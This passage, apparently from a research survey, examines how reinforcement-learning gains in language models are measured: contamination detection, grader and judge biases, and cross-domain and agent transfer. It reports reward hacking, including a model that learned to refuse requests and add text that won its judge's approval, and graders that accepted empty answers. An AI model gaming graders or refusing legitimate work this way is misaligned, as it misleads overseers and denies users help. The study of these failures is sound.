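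The detectors also did little better than guessing when the researchers fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions with worked answers. This training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. A developer could inflate a score this way and leave very little evidence in the model.

Finding questions that leaked into the reinforcement learning data is even harder. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that methods based on probabilities performed about as well as guessing. The paper's own method, Self-Critique, prompts the model to solve a problem, then to solve it a different way, and measures how uncertain the model is about each token. If the pattern of uncertainty is nearly the same in both answers, the model may have settled on one way of solving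 the problem during training. The average AUC was 0.70 for one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 for another, which is better than guessing but too low to tell whether a particular question leaked.

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look at the model's internal signals instead. They remove key information from a question, reword it and measure how much the signals change compared with those for similar questions. In the best case, the AUC was 0.80. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean questions, the method found 46% of leaked ones. On a test with 100 leaked and 900 clean questions, it would flag about 46 leaked questions and 45 clean ones.

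Even that may be optimistic. Each evaluation used 30 olympiad-level problems from a model's training data and 30 questions from AIME 2026. A detector could separate the two sets partly by their style rather than by whether the model had trained on them. Tao and colleagues' AIME experiments avoid this problem by leaking a random half of the same exam.

### Rewriting the test

Testers can check more directly by changing the questions. They can alter the names and numbers in an old test, generate new problems with a program or pay experts to write them, then compare the gains on the old and new questions. Suppose a model scores 60% on the old questions and 50% on rewritten versions before the training. If it scores 75% and 65% afterward, it gained 15 points on both, and memory of the exact questions is an unlikely explanation. If it scores 75% and 53%, 12 of the 15 points didn't carry over to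 the rewritten versions.

This comparison needs more questions than measuring a single gain does, because both gains are noisy. By the earlier rule of thumb, the gains on two tests the size of MATH-500 would have to differ by about 5 points to be significant, although pairing each question with its rewritten version may lower that threshold.

Rewritten questions usually keep the original solution, so a model that answers them correctly may still have been helped by semantic duplicates in its training data. Rewriting can also make a question harder or easier. Problems generated by a program are cheap and certain to be new, but they may cover only a narrow skill, as RandomCalculation does. New questions written by experts are the best test of a broad claim, but they cost more and are no longer new once someone adds them to a training set.

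## Does the grader favour the trained model?

Even when a test is new to every model, grading errors can produce a false gain. A rule-based checker is a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests. A reference-based grader is a language model that checks whether the response matches a known answer. An LLM judge usually compares two responses to an open-ended request and picks the one it rates higher. Each can reward something other than ability. A checker can reward tidy formatting, a reference-based grader can accept text that merely looks like the start of a solution, and an LLM judge can favour longer answers or a familiar style.

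### How grading errors become a gain

Suppose a model's true accuracy is p. The grader marks a share s of the right answers as right, and a share f of the wrong answers as right. The expected score is:

observed score = p·s + (1 − p)·f

If a model solves 60% of the problems before training, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones, the score is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.02, or 54.8%. If training only tidies the format, and the checker then accepts 97% of the right answers, the score rises by 4.2 points to 59.0%, although the model still solves 60% of the problems.

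Grading errors can't create a false gain if their rates stay the same. With fixed s and f, the grader multiplies any true gain by s − f, so a real gain of 10 points shows up as 8.8 in this example. If s or f changes during training, the false gain is p times the change in s plus (1 − p) times the change in f. On a hard test p is small, so accepting more wrong answers raises the score much more than rejecting fewer correct ones. If the model solves only 10% of the problems, the same improvement in formatting adds 0.7 points, but a rise in f from 2% to 8% adds 5.4.

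Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people label a sample of answers to estimate s and f, then solving for the true accuracy:

p = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this correction gives 60% both before and after training, but only if the researchers estimate s and f separately for each model. If they use the starting model's values for both models, the trained model's corrected score is 64.8%, so the correction enlarges the false gain.

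*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, s − f was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led, with high confidence, to the wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A starting model and its trained version are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but researchers have to check that they are.

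The correction also needs many labels. Even with 200 labelled answers from the starting model, half of them correct, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an uncertainty of about 4 points either way in that model's accuracy.

### Checkers that reject right answers

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a measurement on MATH-500 in which a checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which is close to the example above.

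How the tester configures the checker strongly affects which correct answers it accepts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers. The least tolerant accepted 53.8% of them and the most tolerant 95.2%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures on the kinds of answer it was meant to handle. A program produced these rewrites, so a real model's answers may cause fewer errors.

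RLVR teaches a model to satisfy a checker, so s is likely to rise if the benchmark uses the same checker. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to add a box to their answers, and others that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

A coding test gives an extreme example of unequal errors. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and tested it on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Many of the starting model's programs couldn't run because they contained the written code for a line break instead of an actual line break. The researchers' scoring program repaired these programs and ran them again, which raised the starting model's score from 9.8% to 43.1% but raised the RLVR-trained models' scores by at most 0.8 points. RLVR on mathematics improved the MBPP score by 22.6 points with the repair, but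 the gain would have looked like about 55 points without it.

Checkers can also penalize the trained model. Huang and colleagues found that checkers missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. If true accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while s falls from 95% to 90%, the measured gain is 5.8 points instead of 10.

### Graders that accept empty answers

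A language model given the correct answer can recognize equivalent answers that a program misses, but it also tends to accept more wrong ones. In another MATH-500 measurement that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those error rates, a true gain of 10 points would look like 5.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapsed training run in which the model's answers shrank to phrases such as "Thought process:" and the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. The researchers then gave several graders ten responses with no content, including a single space and a single colon. The table shows how often each grader marked these responses as correct on a set of questions from many subjects.

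| Grader | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These models are now old, and further training can fix the fault. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter grader on 20,000 examples of empty openings labelled as wrong, and it accepted none of the ten responses on this test.

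Training against a rule-based checker gives a model no reason to learn tricks that fool language-model graders, such as answering with a colon. The risk is greater when a language model supplies the training reward, because training then reinforces whatever that model accepts. A grader that marks a fixed set of answers more accurately can still be fooled during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small grader to mark more accurately, and the model being trained learned to fool it. They saw no sign of this when they trained with the original, less accurate grader, and the resulting model averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 55.6% for the one trained with the fine-tuned grader.

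### Order, family and length

Judges that compare two responses can be very sensitive to the order of the responses. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models released in 2024. The models picked the first response in 78% of comparisons, and swapping the two responses changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so these judges were often choosing by position.

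Awuni and colleagues also measured whether judges favour models from their own family. A Qwen judge might choose Qwen's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how often different judges chose the same family's answers. Judges from that family chose them 6.7 percentage points more often than other judges did, and adjusting for people's blind verdicts didn't reduce the gap. Familiarity may explain much of the gap, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token.

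Evidence from other models is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 were biased against them and 3 showed almost no bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong own-family bias among the frontier models it used as judges. Testers therefore have to measure their judge's bias and can't assume its direction.

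If a judge favours models from its own family, that bias should partly cancel when someone compares a model with its starting model, since both belong to the same family. It won't cancel if training makes the model write more like the judge, for example by having it imitate answers from the judge's family.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may be better or may only look more thorough. AlpacaEval 2 has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Since 2024 it has offered a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if length gave it no advantage. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on chat requests had a raw win rate of 58.4% and a length-controlled one of 45.1%. After five more passes through the training data, these were 68.8% and 61.2%. The adjustment shrank from 13.3 points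 to 7.6 during one training run, so small differences in the adjusted score deserve caution.

### When the reward and the judge share a taste

If the training reward and the test judge favour the same features in an answer, training can raise the test score by exploiting that overlap. This can happen even when they are different models, if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

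In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using rewards from a small Qwen judge that had learned to imitate the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After about 1,000 steps, gpt-oss-120b also gave the Llama model very high marks. The model had learned to refuse the request and add text that led the judge to approve of the refusal. The researchers read more than 100 of its responses, and all used this strategy.

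The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, although OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. Two Qwen models trained the same way did not do as well. Still, this one case shows that a high score from a second judge can't replace reading the answers.

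### Training on chat and training on mathematics

Yin and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of the training prompts from that of the reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or everyday chat requests. The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences. The reward model scores the whole response without being given a correct answer.

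| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
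| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training raised the mathematics score almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts involved mathematics or statistics. It also raised the coding score by 24 points. Neither score relied on an LLM judge. On the two conversation benchmarks, all the models improved, but those trained with an answer check levelled off well below the chat-trained model.

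Yin and colleagues conclude that the models reason better, because reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% and format errors were rare even before training. But they counted garbled and endlessly repeated answers as reasoning errors, so some of the fall could come from the models learning to finish their answers. Elicitation of abilities the models already had would also explain why such different kinds of training produced nearly the same gains.

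RLVR's effect on conversation probably has a similar cause. The starting model hit the token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard requests, compared with 3.2% after RLVR on mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct already had post-training for conversation, and RLVR only moved its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to between 25.0% and 27.2%, while chat training raised it to 45.9%.

The large conversational gains from chat training depend on a judge, Qwen2-72B. Yin and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the trained models again. The table shows two of them.

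| Benchmark and training | Qwen2-72B as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, RLVR on mathematics | 29.9% | 8.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat training | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| Arena-Hard, RLVR on mathematics | 64.2% | 32.8% |
| Arena-Hard, chat training | 79.4% | 40.5% |

The chat-trained model stayed ahead on both benchmarks, and its leads were much larger than Gemini's margin of error of about 2 points. Yin and colleagues are right that the judge didn't create the model's advantage. But the lead shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard.

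That is partly because two models that both rarely win can't differ much in win rate. Comparing odds instead of win rates allows for this. On AlpacaEval, the chat-trained model's odds of winning were 3.7 times the other model's with the Qwen judge and 2.9 times with Gemini. On Arena-Hard, the ratio fell from 2.1 with Qwen to 1.4 with Gemini. So the direction of the result seems solid, but its size depends heavily on the judge. Gemini didn't judge the starting model, so we don't know how much of the 57-point gain on AlpacaEval would remain with Gemini as the judge.

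The main judge belongs to the same family as the trained model, and using a reward model from that family might increase any bias. As a partial check, the study used one reward model based on Qwen3 and another based on Llama 3.2. They led to nearly equal scores from the Qwen judge, 53.5% and 54.0% on AlpacaEval and 81.3% and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. However, both reward models were trained on the same preference data, which may favour the same kinds of responses as the judges. No people rated the responses, so we don't know whether users would prefer the chat-trained model by a similar margin.

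### Checking the grader

When a rule-based checker marks the test, people can read every answer it rejected without knowing which model wrote it. If the model in the earlier example took a 500-question test, they would find about 30 wrongly rejected answers from before training and 9 from after. That difference of 21 questions accounts for the whole 4.2-point gain. Reading a sample of accepted answers would give a rough estimate of f.

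Researchers should also save both models' raw responses and run the final version of the answer extractor on all of them. People often repair an extractor after noticing that it misses some of the trained model's answers, and unless they rescore the starting model, its score still comes from the unrepaired version. Running a second checker on the same responses takes almost no extra work. If the two checkers give very different gains, part of the gain probably comes from formatting.

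Human marking is less decisive for conversation. Awuni and colleagues used labels from two people, who agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. One person marking a small sample therefore won't settle a difference of a few points, but would still notice a model that refuses every request.

A second judge should come from a different family from both the first judge and the reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three frontier models from different families and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. According to Gupta and Joshi, that study found that a weak medical judge became less reliable as training went on, with the share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't met rising from 39% to 65%. Adding more judges helps less when they make similar errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth only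 about two independent votes for this reason.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family mark new responses every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the other judge's don't, the model is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its responses. A constant bias in either judge can't produce that pattern.

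Testers should show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This stops the judge from favouring a model because of where its answer appears, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference in those pairs. Testers can check for length bias by comparing the models only on requests where their answers were about equally long. They should also report the unadjusted result, because the trained model may have had good reason to write more on the other requests.

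Tu and colleagues advise grading with a program instead of a judge wherever a program can check the answer. Where a judge is unavoidable, they recommend rewording its instructions and reporting how much the result changes, since small rewordings can move scores by as much as the gains that papers report.

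## Does the gain reach tasks unlike the training?

A gain can be limited to tasks like those in the training even if it holds up on new questions, under matched settings, over several training runs and with a sound grader. Finding out whether it extends further takes an experiment designed to test that.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should name the target tasks before training starts, so that they can't pick out the benchmarks where scores happened to rise. They should also confirm that the model got better at its training task, because gains on other tasks can't be transfer if the model learned nothing from that one.

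The target tasks should vary in how closely they resemble the training. A model trained on small number puzzles could be tested on larger puzzles of the same kind, then a different kind of puzzle, then competition mathematics, and finally questions about contracts. A skill that transfers should help most on the tasks closest to the training. A model that improves on contracts but not on other puzzles has probably changed in some more general way, such as finishing its answers more often.

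Distance is hard to judge by eye. Even the held-out questions of a benchmark may be so similar to its training questions that they hardly test generalization. A measure called the Oracle Performance Gap checks for this by training one copy of a model on the benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", on the test questions themselves:

gap = score after training on the test questions − score after training on the training questions

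Suppose the starting model scores 40%, the first copy 70% and the oracle 72%. The gap between the first copy and the oracle is only 2 points, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that the model could handle anything new. The oracle's score also helps measure transfer from other kinds of training. A puzzle-trained copy that scores 46% has gained 6 points, compared with the 32 the oracle gained from direct practice. But a small gap can also arise because reinforcement learning is a slow way to memorize answers, as Wang and colleagues' experiment with leaked questions suggests.

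A control benchmark is a test on which the claimed mechanism should produce a different result. If puzzles teach a model to search and check its work, its scores on simple factual questions should hardly change. If those scores rise as much as its mathematics scores, something other than search and checking probably caused the gains.

The most useful addition is a placebo arm, named after the dummy pills in drug trials. Researchers train a second copy of the starting model for just as long, on the same prompts, with a reward that carries no information about the right answer. They can reward every answer in the required format, or reward answers at random. The quantity of interest is the trained arm's gain minus the placebo arm's gain:

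effect = (T − S) − (P − S) = T − P

Here S is the starting model's score on the target task, T is its score after real training and P is its score after placebo training. If puzzle training raises a mathematics score from 50% to 56% and placebo training raises it to 54%, correct rewards account for 2 of the 6 points. S cancels out, so the low starting scores that Chandak and colleagues found in several papers couldn't inflate the effect.

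Testers still have to check each model's gain separately, because placebo training can lower scores. If the real training leaves a score at 50% and training with random rewards lowers it to 46%, the effect is +4 points although neither model improved. Even a clear effect shows only that correct rewards mattered. To show that the puzzles mattered, researchers also need to train a third model with correct rewards on an unrelated task.

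The main comparisons in the studies below test trained models against their starting models or each other, without a placebo arm. They can therefore show where scores rose and fell, but often not why.

### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues tested 18 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that other teams had already trained with reinforcement learning. They compared each model with its starting model on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 points on benchmarks from their training domains and lost 3.19 points on the others.

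| Model | Trained on | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 |
| Skywork-o1 (8B) | Mathematics and code | +6.96 | −26.41 |
| Absolute Zero Coder (7B) | Code | +30.12 | −23.31 |
| Absolute Zero Coder (14B) | Code | +25.01 | +24.34 |
| Average of all 18 | – | +2.87 | −3.19 |

DeepScaleR's mathematics gains held up in other teams' reruns, and it also improved outside mathematics, though by less than a third as much. Only 10 of the 18 models improved in their own domains. The other eight are poor tests of transfer because their training produced no measurable gain to carry over.

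Some of the largest score changes seem to come from failures to extract the model's answers. In TabFact, a model judges whether a statement about a table is true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. Skywork-o1 scored 64.2% before training and 7.1% after it. Losing the skill would only have lowered its score to about 50%, so the marking program probably failed to extract most of its answers.

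The same fault can create gains. OREAL-7B and the larger Absolute Zero model have two of the study's three largest out-of-domain gains, and their starting models scored 8.6% and 4.3% on TabFact.

The averages also depend heavily on single tests, because Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of answers. The smaller Absolute Zero model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain tests, and its GSM8K score rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. Its average still fell by 23 points, mainly because its score on LegalBench, a large collection of legal questions, dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%. If the nine tests were weighted equally, the average would have risen by about 14 points.

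Outliers don't explain the overall loss, though. Without the three largest gains and the three largest losses, the average out-of-domain change is still −2.2 points. That is reasonable evidence that these models, as tested, did not get better at everything, but much weaker evidence that they lost ability, because unreadable answers may also have affected the less extreme scores.

### Training on one domain at a time

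Released models differ in their data, algorithms and length of training. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from one domain, with the same algorithm and settings. None improved significantly on its out-of-domain tests taken together. The mathematics model gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 outside it.

Training on mathematics helped with code but not with knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects helped with mathematics, but the model got worse at the subjects it was trained on. Hu and colleagues suggest that gains transfer between domains that use similar patterns of reasoning. They had one language model label each step of another's solutions as planning, calculating, checking and so on, then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains. The difference was 0.18 between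 mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-heavy subjects, and 0.69 between code and those subjects.

This fits the transfer between mathematics and code. But two knowledge-heavy tests differed by only 0.19 on average, and Hu and colleagues report that training on one knowledge-heavy subject did not help with the others. Missing knowledge is a simpler explanation for that result, because practice at finance problems doesn't teach a model which drugs interact.

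The gain in mathematics after knowledge training should also be treated with caution, although Hu and colleagues mark it as significant. The model's AIME score rose from 27.9% to 32.3%, while its other three mathematics scores rose by a percentage point or less. Hu and colleagues collected 16 answers to each AIME and AMC question and one to every other question, then weighted each test by its number of answers. AIME's 30 questions therefore count almost as much as the 500 in MATH-500.

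The printed formula for the significance test differs from the standard one, and it is unclear whether the test treats repeated answers as independent. If it does, it treats a gain of little more than one AIME question as though 480 separate questions supported it. The mathematics model's out-of-domain result doesn't have this problem because each of those benchmarks was run only once, but related questions within a benchmark could still make its estimated error too small.

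A further run was an exception to the general pattern. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere, and the study reports both gains as significant. The 1.41 points is an average of very different changes. The model's score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on the Python problems in MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Training on mathematics problems teaches a model almost no medicine, so MedQA is an accidental control benchmark here, and the 33-point rise suggests that the model learned to give its answers in a usable form.

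The results are also noisy. Hu and colleagues report MATH-500 scores of 87.1% and 72.6% for two versions of the Qwen model after one pass through the mathematics data. The starting model scored 84.2%. Whether it came from training or testing, the 14.5-point gap between the two versions is several times larger than the average changes in dispute.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 released reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

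They then ran a matched experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without post-training, using about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. They trained two others to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, one on solutions written with thinking mode on and the other on solutions written with it off.

| Test | Starting model | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off | Reinforcement learning |
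|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 37.0% | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores in the full set of tests. The programming result is the best sign of transfer, because reinforcement learning raised that score by 11 points while both kinds of imitation lowered it. The fall of about 27 points on IFEval is the clearest sign that imitation did damage.

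Other score changes are weaker evidence of a change in capability. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so scores of 2% and 3% probably reflect unreadable answers, and even the starting model scored below chance. On ACPBench, three different kinds of training all raised the score by 55 to 59 points, which suggests that the starting model had trouble answering in the required format. A control model trained only on that format might have gained nearly as much.

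The paper's summary measure can also mislead. Its Transferability Index divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. On the other reasoning tests, the copy that imitated solutions without thinking has an index of 741.5%, compared with 79.6% for the copy trained with reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning copy scored higher on three of those four tests. The imitating copy's index is so high because it improved very little at mathematics, so its gain on the other tests was divided by a very small number.

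To see why the methods differ, Huan and colleagues measured how far each one moved the model's token probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation without thinking. In one example, a user asked for a resignation email to their boss. After imitation with thinking on, 158 tokens in the response, including several uses of "Wait", had a different rank than under the starting model, compared with 14 after reinforcement learning.

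The copies in the original experiment differed in both their training signal and who wrote the answers they learned from. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* separates the two effects and concludes that the source of the answers matters most. Training transfers better when it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written, whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. This makes sense, because training a model on its own answers is less likely to change how it writes about everything else.

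Hochlehnert and colleagues found that supervised training generalized better than reinforcement learning, but they measured a different kind of generalization. They tested whether gains reached new questions in mathematics and closely related science, while Huan and colleagues tested whether gains reached programming, planning and conversation. The two studies hardly disagree on new mathematics questions. In Huan and colleagues' study, imitation with thinking on took the model to 37.0% on AIME 2025, one point behind reinforcement learning.

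The starting models differed too. Several of the reinforcement learning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested began from one that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning had less left to add than in a model with no post-training. The imitated solutions also came from different teacher models, and their quality and variety could affect how well a model generalizes. Both findings could therefore be right, since imitating a strong teacher may be a good way to improve a model at mathematics but risky if the model has to do other work. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then comparing them on new mathematics and on other fields.

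### When a correct method doesn't carry over

Transfer can fail even when a model has learned a sound method. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, studied this with a task that made the method visible. The model reads a short program that turns one string of digits into another, then has to find two different inputs that produce a given output.

Suppose each output digit is the difference between two neighbouring input digits. The model can choose one input digit and calculate the others from it, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration. They used a language model to label the method in each answer, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 samples.

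They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 such programs and tested it on tasks increasingly unlike the training. On unseen programs of the same kind, it got about 91% right and used derivation 85% of the time. When the task required three to six solutions instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%. When the output had a different length from the input, accuracy fell to 6%, and the model used derivation 48% of the time. In most failures, it kept guessing until it ran out of tokens. The model clearly had the right method but didn't use it reliably when the output length changed, which is when it most needed to.

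The remedy was to add an equal number of problems with exactly one valid input. If the input is a six-digit string, a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so nearly all the reward goes to answers the model derived. Over three training runs, adding these problems raised average accuracy on the hardest test from 5.3% to 21.7%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 3.5 points. The new problems were less like the test than the original ones, because they asked for a single solution. Adding more programs of the original kind did not help, so the gain came from rewarding derivation rather than from greater variety.

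After mixed training, the model used the right method, derivation, in 93% of its answers on the hardest test but got fewer than a quarter right. When Pang and Wang raised the share of single-solution problems to three in four, the model used derivation more often but was less accurate, partly because it made more calculation errors.

Pang and Wang also tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. The starting model averaged 35.1%, the model with the original training 35.9% and the model with mixed training 39.8%. The original training is a demanding control because it used the same algorithm and a very similar task. But nine extra correct answers on AIME and AMC account for 4.2 of the 4.7 points that the mixed model gained over the starting model, so the result is only suggestive.

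The main finding also comes from a single model, which Pang and Wang chose because it suited the experiment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the task too poorly to be useful, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct mastered it within 20 steps. The study shows that a learned method can fail under a moderate shift, but not how often it does.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent takes a series of actions, reading the result of each before choosing the next. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. On average, the larger model gained 41.5 points in its training environment and 3.4 in the others, compared with 50.7 and 3.3 for the smaller model. The table shows the larger model's changes in points.

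| Trained in | WebShop (shopping) | SearchQA (web search) | TextCraft (crafting game) | ALFWorld (household) | BabyAI (grid world) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

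The strongest evidence for a shared skill is the 18.5-point gain in shopping after training on search. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the starting model pasted the user's whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained model searched for the key details. The gains in BabyAI are less informative. Training in any of the other four environments raised that score by 6 to 13 points, which could simply reflect practice at giving valid commands. A control run that rewards only valid commands would test this.

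Training in BabyAI cut the larger model's shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But the same training raised the smaller model's shopping score from 15.3% to 28.4%, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two starting versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four environments, including WebShop and ALFWorld, with three seeds for each experiment. Of 18 average scores in environments outside the training, 16 were lower than before training. For instance, the first version's ALFWorld score fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after training in WebShop.

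Part of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues probably comes from what the models had learned beforehand. Llama could hardly complete any WebShop tasks at first, so Liu and colleagues gave the first version 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, which raised its score to 34.4%. Further training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, then cut the score to 15.0%, which was still well above where Llama began, so the model lost only some of what it had just learned. But the first version had no such preparation in ALFWorld, so its loss there looks like real damage to an existing ability.

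The second version had also imitated recorded attempts from every environment except Sokoban. Its WebShop and ALFWorld scores then held up better during later training than the first version's did, but its Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% after training in WebShop, while the first version's barely changed. Imitation apparently protected the two abilities somewhat but made the one it left out easier to lose, which fits the forgetting that Huan and colleagues saw.

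Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in about half of its training attempts. In a household task, the text might mention the colour of a wall. With this change, the first version's ALFWorld score after WebShop training was 17.8% instead of 10.8%. But 14 of the 15 out-of-environment scores with the added text were still below the starting level, so the method mostly limits the losses.

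They also found that training on Sokoban preserved other abilities better than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. They attribute this to Sokoban's longer plans and more detailed descriptions, but with only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking. The ranking does agree with Pang and Wang's finding that the training tasks most similar to the target aren't always the most helpful.

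These teams trained models with at most 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues work at Meta, which develops large models, but their controlled experiment used one with 8 billion. The results may not carry over to frontier systems, which are much larger and usually train on many kinds of task at once. Even between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the effect reversed, with the same BabyAI training raising the shopping score at one size and lowering it at the other.

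## What papers report and what readers need

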